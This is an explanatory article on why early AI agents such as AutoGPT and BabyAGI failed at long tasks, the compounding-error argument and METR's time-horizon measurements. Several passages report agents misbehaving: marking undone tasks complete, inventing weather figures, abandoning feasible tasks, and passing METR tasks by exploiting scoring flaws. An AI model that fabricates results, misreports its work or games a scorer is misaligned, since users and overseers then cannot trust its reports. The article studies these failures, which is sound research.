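# Why chained AI agents fail over long tasks, and what fixes it

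## The agent programs of 2023 and how they worked

An AI agent is a language model that another program runs repeatedly to carry out a task with many steps, such as searching the web, reading the results, writing a file and deciding what to do next. Such agents became widely known in the spring of 2023 through two small open-source programs, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, which gave OpenAI's GPT models a goal and left them to pursue it alone. The programs rarely finished long tasks. The usual explanation is that small chances of error at each step accumulate over many steps until failure is nearly certain. Agents can now finish far longer tasks, so either that explanation was incomplete or its assumptions now hold less well. Knowing which is true would help people decide how far to trust an agent with long tasks, and judge when an AI system could carry out a dangerous project without human help.

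### Models, tools and scaffolds

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. It answers a question by producing one fragment of text at a time. It keeps nothing from one request to the next, so each request has to include everything the model should take into account, such as instructions, earlier exchanges or a document. All of this has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text the model can process at once.

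A model only produces text, so it acts on the world through tool calls. Its instructions list some commands, such as a web search, and a format for requesting them. When the model writes a request in that format, an ordinary program called the scaffold runs the command and includes the result in the next text the model receives. The scaffold also sends the model its prompts, stores notes and determines when to call the model again. The model and scaffold together make up the agent. A step is one unit of the agent's work that can be right or wrong, such as a search query, an edit or a deduction.

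Because the context window is small, most scaffolds add a store of notes outside the model. Lilian Weng's *LLM Powered Autonomous Agents* (2023) compares the context to short-term memory and the store to long-term memory. The store usually converts each note into a list of numbers, with similar lists for notes that have similar meanings. The scaffold can then fetch the notes closest to a query and paste them into the prompt.

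None of these parts was new in March 2023. LangChain, a company that makes a framework for building software on language models, thought AutoGPT and BabyAGI stood out for their long-term objectives, which called for new ways of planning and a different use of memory. The game developer Toran Bruce Richards wrote AutoGPT, according to ETCentric's *Auto-GPT Generates Social Sizzle, Ushers in Era of AI Agents* (2023), and the venture capitalist Yohei Nakajima wrote BabyAGI. AutoGPT came out on 30 March and BabyAGI on 2 April. Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy* called autonomous agents the fifth "killer app" of the new AI. By 21 April, more than 100,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had starred AutoGPT. The investment firm Sequoia Capital pointed out that this was more than had starred the programming language Go. Sequoia Capital's *Exploring Autonomous Agents* described AutoGPT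 as "a light prompting layer running on a recursive loop", with a persistent memory and the ability to run code it had written.

### BabyAGI: a to-do list that refills itself

BabyAGI starts with a goal from the user and a list holding one task, "Make a todo list". In each cycle it takes the first task off the list and calls the model three times. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide*, which rebuilds the program in that framework, prints all three prompts.

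The first call executes the task. The model receives the goal, the task, and the names of up to five earlier tasks that the scaffold has looked up in its store. The scaffold then saves the model's answer in the store under the task's name. In the second call, the model receives the goal, the task just done, its result, and the open tasks, with an instruction to create new tasks that do not overlap with the open ones. The third call puts the open tasks in order. The model receives the goal and the tasks' names, and returns the names as a numbered list. Then the next cycle begins.

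Several weaknesses follow from what each prompt leaves out. The look-up returns the names of earlier tasks without their results, so a prompt to compare two temperatures may show that they were looked up but not give their values. The call that creates tasks includes no list of finished ones, so the model can easily propose a finished task again. The call that orders the list includes the instruction "Do not remove any tasks." The scaffold never checks whether the goal has been met. In the Python version, the loop runs until it reaches the user's limit on cycles, or forever if no limit is set.

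LangChain's *BabyAGI*, the documentation for a JavaScript version, includes an example run in which the goal was to write a short weather report for San Francisco that day. The model had two tools, a web search and a to-do list generator, and the user allowed ten cycles.

In the first cycle, the model returned a short weather report instead of a to-do list. It gave sunny skies, 70 degrees Fahrenheit, light winds and low humidity. The report may not have been accurate, but it was what the user had asked for. The scaffold stored it as the result of task 1 and prompted the model for more tasks. The model returned eight, including finding the past week's average wind speed and making two graphs. After the second cycle, the list held twelve tasks, the last cut off mid-sentence, and writing the report was never one of them.

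The fourth task was to find the past week's average precipitation. The agent instead returned a forecast for the coming days of "7-hour rain and snow with 24-hour rain accumulation", which looks like a misread caption from a weather site's maps. Two cycles later the agent's forecast was mostly sunny, and one cycle after that it was rain and snow again. The eighth and ninth tasks called for graphs. The agent had no tool that could draw one, but the model answered the ninth by referring to "the graph created", and the scaffold crossed the task off. The tenth task repeated the fifth, which was to find the average wind speed over the past month. The result was 3.2 metres per second the first time and 2.7 the second.

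The program is no better at admitting what it lacks when it has no search tool. In the run printed in the *User Guide*, the model had no access to weather data but reported that it had gathered some, with a low of 55 degrees and a high of 68. One cycle later, it gave the day's range as 60 to 70. The guide's introduction describes BabyAGI as an agent that can "generate and pretend to execute tasks".

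### AutoGPT: one command at a time

AutoGPT makes a single, much longer call in each cycle. The prompt gives the model a name, a role and the user's goals, followed by a list of constraints. These include a short-term memory limit of about 4,000 words and an instruction to save important information to files. The prompt then lists the available commands. The original program, whose prompt Weng reproduces, had twenty, from searching Google and running Python files to sending a tweet and starting further agents. The prompt ends with notes fetched from the store, the recent history, and a request for the next command.

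AutoGPT requires the model to reply in a fixed format with two parts. Under "thoughts" the model writes its current thought, its reasoning, a plan, self-criticism and a summary for the user. Under "command" it names one command and the details needed to run it. The scaffold runs the command and adds the result to the history, and the cycle repeats until the model issues a command to signal that it has finished. Unlike BabyAGI, AutoGPT therefore returns results to the model and has a way to end the run.

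That is enough for the same small goal. LangChain's *AutoGPT* prints the full text the model received in a run on 18 April 2023, again for a San Francisco weather report. In the first cycle the model searched for the current weather, and the search returned 54 degrees and sunny. In the second it wrote the report to a file, and in the third it signalled that it was finished, less than half a minute after the start. A second printed run, in the JavaScript version of LangChain's *AutoGPT*, took the same three cycles.

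The report from 18 April contains a high of 62 degrees, a low of 50 and no chance of rain, none of which is in the search result. The model had written under "criticism" that it needed to make sure the report was accurate, and then issued the command that saved the made-up figures. The model fills in the criticism field, but nothing in the scaffold acts on it. By the third cycle, the model's prompt included the text of the report, fetched from the store as a past event. If the goal had also included planning a picnic, the invented forecast would have been an input to the plan.

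The same prompts show how quickly the context fills up. In the second cycle, the search result appears twice, once from the store and once from the history. By the third, the history has shrunk to a single line confirming that the file was saved, and any other information about earlier work has to come from the look-up. This does no harm over three cycles, but in a run of fifty, the model loses any result that the look-up fails to fetch, unless it wrote the result to a file and reads that file again.

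A slightly bigger task exposed other faults. In LangChain's *AutoGPT example finding Winning Marathon Times*, a user asked an agent running GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for a table of Boston Marathon winners over five years. The first search gave too little detail. The model wrote that it must now read a web page directly, but it ran another search instead. On the third cycle it read the correct Wikipedia page. It then wrote the table to a file, wrote the same table to a second file, and wrote it to a third with a row added for the cancelled 2020 race. It displayed the third file twice before stopping after nine cycles. The table was correct for the men's race, but about half the cycles were unnecessary.

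Wasted cycles cost money, because each one sends the instructions and accumulated notes to a model whose provider charges by the amount of text. Auto-GPT's developers warned in their published notes that it was "just an experiment", was quite expensive to run, and might do poorly on complex business problems. They asked anyone who found otherwise to share their results. Weng, reviewing the field that June, considered the program a good demonstration with "quite a lot of reliability issues", and observed that much of its code existed to interpret the model's output, since a reply with a formatting error could not be run. Weng also named two deeper limits, the models' small context and their difficulty changing a plan when something unexpected went wrong.

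### What the first tests measured

Sample runs are anecdotes, and whoever publishes them chooses which to print. Two research groups tested agents more systematically that year.

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions that are simple in concept but tedious to answer. One asks for the enrolment figure of a particular clinical trial as listed on a US government website. Each question has a single short answer, and there is no credit for partial progress. The questions fall into three levels, based on roughly how many steps and tools a person needed: up to about five steps at Level 1, five to ten at Level 2, and any number at Level 3. One co-author worked at AutoGPT.

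| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Minutes per question, Level 1 | Minutes per question, Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| AutoGPT running GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.6 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4 with plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 6.8 | 10.5 |

Mialon and colleagues called AutoGPT's results disappointing. Its Level 2 score amounts to one correct answer in 245. When the levels are weighted by their number of questions, AutoGPT scores just under 5% overall and GPT-4 with no tools just over 4%. Searching, planning and self-criticism therefore added less than one percentage point, and AutoGPT took longer than a person would. GPT-4 scored far higher with plugins, which are add-on tools for tasks such as web browsing and calculation. But that comparison favours the plugins, because the researchers picked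 suitable ones by hand for each question, while AutoGPT had to choose its own tools. The researchers also suspected that AutoGPT's prompt and settings might be partly to blame, and wanted it tested again.

The drop in agents' scores from Level 1 to Level 3 may not be due to task length alone, because questions at the higher levels require more kinds of tools as well as more steps. People's scores hardly dropped across the same levels.

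*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested agents on 812 tasks in working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-sharing site and a shop's management pages. A typical task might be to post a question in the right forum. A harder one might be to find Pittsburgh's art museums, plan a route between them and save it to a project page. A program checked whether the agent had achieved the result, regardless of the steps it took. The agents were simpler than AutoGPT. At each step, the model received the task, the current page and its own previous action, and produced the next action. The best agent, which used GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks. Computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample of the tasks, averaging under two minutes per task.

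Many of the failures had little to do with long chains of actions. Zhou and colleagues at first told the models to stop if a task seemed impossible, since a few were, and GPT-4 gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks. Removing that instruction raised its overall score from 11.70% to the 14.41% above. The older GPT-3.5 tended to invent answers, repeat actions that had already failed, or run out of permitted steps. Length did seem to matter for some tasks. The researchers wrote most tasks as variants of a shared template, and GPT-4 completed every variant for only four of the 61 templates they examined. They noted that copying one named project to a user's account is easy, while copying every project that Facebook has published requires repeating the same action many times.

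All these scores are now out of date. By October 2025, the best agent in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) correctly answered 64.8% of GAIA's public questions. *WebOperator* (2025) collects WebArena results, including 53.0% for an agent using the later model GPT-4o and, more surprisingly, 35.5% for one that still used GPT-4 with a different scaffold.

That last figure suggests that GPT-4 could do much more than the scaffolds of 2023 got out of it. BabyAGI was certainly a poor scaffold, because it didn't pass earlier results to the call that needed them. But the models also made errors that no scaffold caused. GPT-4 planned to read a web page and then issued a search instead, and another model filled a weather report with figures it had not been given. Such errors do little harm in a run of three cycles, but a run of three hundred has many more steps where they can occur. The fault may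 therefore lie in the loop, the model, or the length of the chain.

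## The arithmetic of long chains of steps

The argument that length itself defeats agents has an exact form. Suppose an agent does each step correctly with probability p, its step accuracy, and the task succeeds only if every step does. Two steps both succeed with probability p × p, three with p × p × p, and n steps with:

success rate = pⁿ

An agent with a step accuracy of 95% therefore completes about 36% of its 20-step tasks and 0.6% of its 100-step tasks.

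The formula also gives the longest chain that an agent can finish at a chosen success rate s. Setting pⁿ equal to s and taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(p) = ln(s), so the length, H, is:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Step accuracy p | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success | Length at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 12% | 0.003% | 6.6 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
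| 0.95 | 36% | 0.6% | 14 | 4.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 37% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% | 693 | 223 | 10 |

A length below one means the agent cannot do even one step that reliably. The step error rate, e, is 1 − p. When e is small, ln(p) is very close to −e, so the 50% length is roughly 0.69 divided by e.

Tutorials often introduce the problem of long tasks with figures like these. *Long-Horizon Autonomy*, an online guide to agents, works through an example with 95% accuracy and calls the accumulation of errors "the fundamental blocker".

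### Why LeCun called language models doomed

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning then at Meta and New York University, applied the same formula to large language models (LLMs) in March 2023. He was speaking in NYU's public debate *Do language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, and one of his slides was titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model bases each new token, or fragment of text, on the text so far, including its own earlier output.

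LeCun (2024) showed a version of the slide again in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard. It shows a tree of all the token sequences that a model could write, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. If each token has a probability e of leaving the smaller tree, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which is pⁿ with tokens as the steps. LeCun concluded that the problem was "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In posts reproduced on a Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun granted that training could make e smaller but argued that it could never eliminate the problem.

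A commenter called Razied, quoted in the online essay *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, gave a reason why a model that has gone wrong should stay wrong, which the formula doesn't explain. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and chess books don't report captures that never happened. Once a model has written that the queen was captured when it wasn't, it is continuing a kind of text that was very rare in its training data. It treats the mistake as true, which takes it further from familiar text and makes another mistake more likely. In a test from the same discussion, GPT-4 played legal chess for more than twenty moves, then suggested three illegal moves, mostly because it had lost track of the board.

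This is a better argument than the formula alone because it explains why mistakes would be permanent. But Razied's reasoning applies only to models that learn purely by imitation. According to the discussion, a model trained on many examples of its own mistakes and their corrections could stay coherent for a long time.

The formula also fits badly with what models could already do. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) calculates that a token error rate of 1% gives an 86% chance of at least one error within 200 tokens. The chance reaches 50% at 69 tokens, or about 50 words. Models in 2023 regularly wrote whole pages of coherent text, so either their error rate was far below 1% or most of their wrong tokens did no lasting damage.

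### Small gains in accuracy, large gains in length

LeCun's argument holds the error rate fixed and lets the answer grow without limit. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to calculate how many steps a model can complete at a fixed success rate as its accuracy per step improves. For a 50% success rate, that length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length. Raising step accuracy from 90% to 90.5% lengthens the chain from 6.6 steps to 6.9, but the same half-point gain from 99% to 99.5% lengthens it from 69 steps to 138.

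Sinha and colleagues also calculated the per-step accuracy needed for the 50% length to keep doubling. A length of one step requires 50% accuracy, two steps 70.7%, four steps 84.1%, eight steps 91.7% and sixteen steps 95.8%. The accuracy gain needed for each doubling shrinks from 21 percentage points to 4, so anyone who looked only at single-step tests would think progress was stalling.

Razied used the same arithmetic to make the opposite point, that halving the error rate, "a truly outstanding feat", only doubles the length. The formula can't settle which reading is right because it doesn't include how hard it is to halve the error rate. It does give the error rate needed for a particular task. To finish 1,000 steps with 80% success, an agent can make no more than one fatal error in about 4,500 steps on average. LeCun's conclusion holds for that task only if models stop improving before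 they reach that rate.

The length of task an agent can complete depends as much on the required success rate as on the agent's accuracy at each step. For any agent that fits the formula, the length it can complete with a 50% success rate is 3.1 times the length at 80% and 69 times the length at 99%. These ratios are the same for every such agent because ln(p) cancels when one length is divided by another. Ord (2025) derives the same ratios in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measuring length in human working time, and notes that each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the length by about ten.

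Ord's rule of thumb is that doubling a task's length squares its success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Going from 50% to 99% success on a task of the same length requires cutting the error rate 69-fold, or halving it just over six times. An agent that impresses people in a demonstration may therefore be several generations away from one that can do the same task unsupervised.

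### The four premises

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions whether it describes real systems. Miranda lists three conditions for the formula: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and nothing can repair them. A fourth, which Miranda does not list, is that every step is necessary. Any of the four can fail while the others hold.

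If only some steps are necessary, the exponent is smaller. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 0.6% of 100-step tasks when all 100 steps are necessary, but 60% when only ten are.

A constant error rate means that the hundredth step is as risky as the first. If the risk is instead 5% at the first step, half of that at the second, a third of it at the third, and so on, the agent completes 77% of its 100-step tasks. If the risk rises along the way, the agent does worse than the formula predicts. The length of a task can also affect its opening steps. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) found that asking for twice as many steps made two models less accurate on the steps that the short and long versions shared.

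Whether the formula pⁿ requires the steps to be independent depends on how p is defined. The chance of getting n steps right always equals the chance of getting the first right, times the chance of getting the second right given that the first was, and so on. If each of those conditional chances is p, the answer is exactly pⁿ, whatever happens after a mistake. Bachmann and Nagarajan state the argument in this careful form. But people often estimate p as an average over many steps and tasks, and then independence matters a great deal.

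If any mistake fails a 20-step task, an agent with an average step accuracy of 95% can succeed anywhere from 0% to 95% of the time, depending on how its mistakes are spread across runs. It never succeeds if every run contains exactly one mistake. It succeeds 95% of the time if all the mistakes fall in the same 5% of runs and every step of those runs is wrong. If errors are independent, it succeeds about 36% of the time.

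When tasks differ in difficulty, an agent's success rate over many steps is higher than its average step accuracy would suggest. Suppose an agent's step accuracy is 99.9% on half of its tasks and 90.1% on the other half. The average is still 95%, but over 100 steps the agent succeeds on 45% of tasks, almost all of them in the easy half. Real agents show this kind of clustering. Zhao cites an analysis of repeated attempts at the same task, in which the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of sets, while about 60% would be expected if attempts were independent.

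Errors can also depend on one another and make long tasks harder. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy on repetitive tasks dropped sharply, typically at a length between 10 and 300, instead of declining at the steady rate that independent errors would produce. The paper attributed the drop to errors at different positions reinforcing one another, though an error rate that rose during the task would also make the decline steepen.

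LeCun has acknowledged that he is assuming errors are independent. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) recounts a 2024 interview in which he called this a strong assumption. A 2025 version of the slide, which the news site PPC Land quotes, includes the words "assuming independence of errors".

The ability to repair errors affects success on long tasks the most. *Faith and Fate* (2023), by Dziri, Lu and colleagues, gives the mathematics for a task in which correct work goes wrong at each step with probability e and wrong work becomes correct again with probability c. As the task gets longer, the chance that the work is correct approaches c / (c + e) instead of zero. With an error rate of 1% per step, the long-run success rate is 50% if the chance of repair is 1% and 90% if it is 9%. Dziri and colleagues expected c to be tiny because they were considering a model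 that returns to the right answer by luck. An agent that runs tests and fixes the errors it finds might have a much larger c.

### How many of the steps have to be right

The assumption that every step is necessary is often false. AutoGPT's table of Boston Marathon winners was correct for the men's race even though about half of the run's cycles were unnecessary.

Many tasks also have more than one right answer. LeCun's tree allows for this by counting a token as an error only if it rules out every correct answer. The formal versions are stricter. Bachmann and Nagarajan assume a single correct response, so a harmless synonym would count as a failure, and the main proof in *Faith and Fate* assumes a single valid line of reasoning. Sinha and colleagues point out that in a more realistic task, an agent could depart from its given plan and still be right.

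A model can get a long multiplication right even when some of its written steps are wrong. *Faith and Fate* reports that when a model multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers and got the right answer, its written working contained at least one error in 82.3% of cases. Multiplying together the accuracies of the written steps would therefore have underestimated how often the answer was right. These correct answers are not evidence of skill, because the researchers suspected that the model had seen many such products in training and was partly recalling them.

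Two studies suggest that much of the working that reasoning models write out before they answer has little effect on the answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) tracked how likely each possible answer was after each step. The models often settled on an answer in a single step, well before they stopped reasoning, and the later steps left its probability unchanged. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) scored each step by its causal effect on the answer. In one small model solving competition mathematics, only 2.3% of steps scored above 0.7.

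When an agent runs a command that deletes the wrong file, every later step has to work with the changed files, whereas a wrong sentence in a model's reasoning may change nothing.

Some tasks do depend on every step, and the formula fits those well. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine small or older models on artificial tasks of up to 32 steps. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, exponential decline fitted the results better than a straight line or a sudden threshold. Success fell fastest on a task that required following a hidden chain, using a tool to reveal each link. No model completed more than a third of its 16-step chains. Among the other three tasks, success fell fastest on one that required a series of edits to a short string, where one wrong edit spoiled everything after it. For the strongest models, it fell slowest on one that required tracking a single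 variable through a list of assignments, many of which were distractions. One would expect this order if the number of necessary steps matters, though the tasks also differ in other ways. The models' average step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third of the longer runs to 44% in the last third, so a good fit to the curve did not mean that the error rate was constant.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, turn the idea of unequal steps into a formula. They divide the n tokens of a text into k key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and the rest, which follow almost automatically from what came before. The two groups have separate error rates:

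success rate ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If the error rate of the ordinary tokens is close to zero, success depends almost entirely on k, and so on how k grows as the text or task gets longer. The table shows four ways k could grow for an agent that has ten decisive steps in a 100-step task, gets each of them right 95% of the time, and never fails at the other steps. In all four cases, the agent completes 60% of its 100-step tasks.

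| How the number of decisive steps grows | Decisive steps in a 10,000-step task | Success over 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 1,000 | practically 0% |
| With the square root of length | 100 | 0.6% |
| With the logarithm of length | 20 | 36% |
| Not at all | 10 | 60% |

Arbuzov and colleagues argue that k grows more slowly than length and may stop growing, because even a book-length argument depends on a limited number of critical decisions. This is plausible for a book that develops one thesis, but less so for a task such as correcting a thousand unrelated records, where each record adds its own chance of failure.

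Their evidence does not establish that k grows more slowly than n. They rely on studies that found about 5% to 10% of tokens to be key. If that share stays the same at every length, k grows in proportion to n, and the decline is still exponential, only slower. The main measurement also identifies tokens that are hard to predict without distant context, rather than tokens whose errors ruin the result. A wrong digit in a sum can ruin the result even if the line above contains everything needed to calculate it.

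Concentrating errors in a few places does not help if the number of fatal errors stays the same. Suppose 1% of tokens are fatally wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, a 100-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct. If they all fall on ten key tokens, each of those tokens has a 10% error rate, and the chance is 35%. Long tasks become easier only if some errors are harmless or if decisive steps become rarer as the task goes on.

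Two studies of failed agents are consistent with the idea that a few steps are decisive, but they don't establish it. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes runs of dozens or even hundreds of steps in which a single early decision caused the failure. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) uses 184 failed runs, each labelled with one decisive error, defined as the earliest critical one. Every failed run would have an earliest critical error even if all its steps were necessary, so these labels can't show how many other steps could have ruined the task. Finding that number would also require counting the decisive steps in successful runs. For text, Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet measured k and the two error rates together on a single benchmark, and they present their curves as arguments from supporting evidence, not as fits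 to data.

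## Measuring how long a task an AI agent can finish

Decisive steps are hard to count in real work, so METR, a research non-profit, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the task length at which METR predicts an agent will succeed half the time. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should complete about half of the two-hour tasks in METR's collection, a higher share of shorter tasks and a lower share of longer ones.

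METR (2025) announced the measure and reported that the time experts needed for a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it. METR also observed that agents seemed to struggle more with carrying out a long series of actions than with any single step. That fits the argument about accumulating errors, but human time is only a rough measure of the number of steps, because a task that takes a person all day may have many steps or a few very hard ones.

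### From a set of tasks to a time horizon

METR starts by collecting tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed. Time Horizon 1.1, the suite it introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Of these, 66 are very short tasks, and the rest come from two collections: 157 from HCAST and five machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench. The shortest task takes a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours.

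METR then hires professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average, asks them to do each task as fast as they can, and times them. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. A task typically gets about four attempts, according to a reanalysis of METR's data by the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid timings and uses an expert's estimate instead.

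Next, METR connects the model to a scaffold and runs it independently on every task several times, currently six. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, says that staff choose the scaffold using a small, separate set of tasks. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and correct the results.

An agent's success rate is usually close to 100% on very short tasks and falls as the tasks get longer. METR fits a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S, to the logarithm of the human time. A research note that METR (2026) published in March sets out the formula, which simplifies to:

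success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task. METR chooses h and β separately for each agent, so that the curve fits its passes and failures as well as possible. When t equals h, the success rate is 1/2, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the success rate to 80% and solving for t gives:

80% horizon = h / 4^(1/β)

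If h is eight hours, the 80% horizon is two hours when β is 1, but only 30 minutes when β is 0.5.

Some of METR's tasks are closely related, so METR weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 similar tasks then counts as much as four unrelated ones. To estimate the uncertainty in a horizon, METR draws thousands of random samples from its task families, tasks and runs, and refits the curve to each sample. The 95% confidence interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

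Finally, METR plots the horizons of the best models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons. The method therefore doesn't build in the exponential growth that the chart shows.

### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the agent works. The agent is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it completes, partly because it often writes code in one go and needs to look up less.

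An agent with a two-hour time horizon can't do half of all the work that takes people two hours, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. The people METR times are also new to the tasks, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

The kind of work matters even more. A January note from METR (2026), by one of the original paper's main authors, reports that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. According to the note, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model released in September 2025, had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

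METR doesn't count a batch of short tasks as one long task. It would treat a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. An agent with a long time horizon may therefore still make errors in a batch of short tasks. If it solved each of the thousand problems with 99% reliability, it would almost never get all of them right.

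An agent with a 50% success rate across a set of tasks may complete some of them reliably and consistently fail others. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes on the original suite. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again after a failure would help only with that last group.

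METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers for each agent, so the 80% horizon depends partly on results on tasks of other lengths. According to the January note, an agent that gets better at hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the whole curve tilts to fit the new results.

METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. By the January note's estimate, measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and every agent's 99% horizon would come out as zero. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar. But its data can't show whether the horizon at 99% is 69 times shorter than at 50%, as the formula for independent errors predicts.

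### How fast the horizon has grown

The March 2025 paper found that the horizons of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The suite then had 170 tasks, of which only 14 took people eight hours or more. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the number of long tasks to 31. The first five horizons below are METR's January 2026 estimates. The last is from that March, after METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting.

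| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 to 3 hours 21 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 | 1 hour 57 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 | 2 hours 50 to 12 hours 9 |
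| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 hours 18 to 66 hours |

The long-run doubling time stayed at seven months with the new suite, although METR had to reuse its old estimates for models from before 2023. Recent growth looked faster because the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 rose by 55% and those for Opus 4.5 by 11%. METR thought the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

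Small changes in the doubling time make a large difference to growth over a year, as the last column of this table shows.

| Task suite | Period | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Original | Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Original | Since 2024 | 109 days | 10 times |
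| Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The faster trend surprised even close observers. In mid-January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) raised the forecast to more than 100 hours and doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to check it.

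The task suite reached its limit that spring. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

METR introduced a larger task suite on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the suite adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones did, and models remain weaker on tasks that call for judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The doubling time is now about 3.6 months (roughly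 110 days), which is between the two figures that Time Horizon 1.1 gave for the periods since 2023 and since 2024. This rate is equivalent to tenfold growth in a year.

### Too few long tasks

A horizon can be estimated precisely only if the suite has enough tasks near that length. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that should take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. When an agent can do most of the longest tasks, there are few results from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is 66 hours, more than twice as long as any task in the suite.

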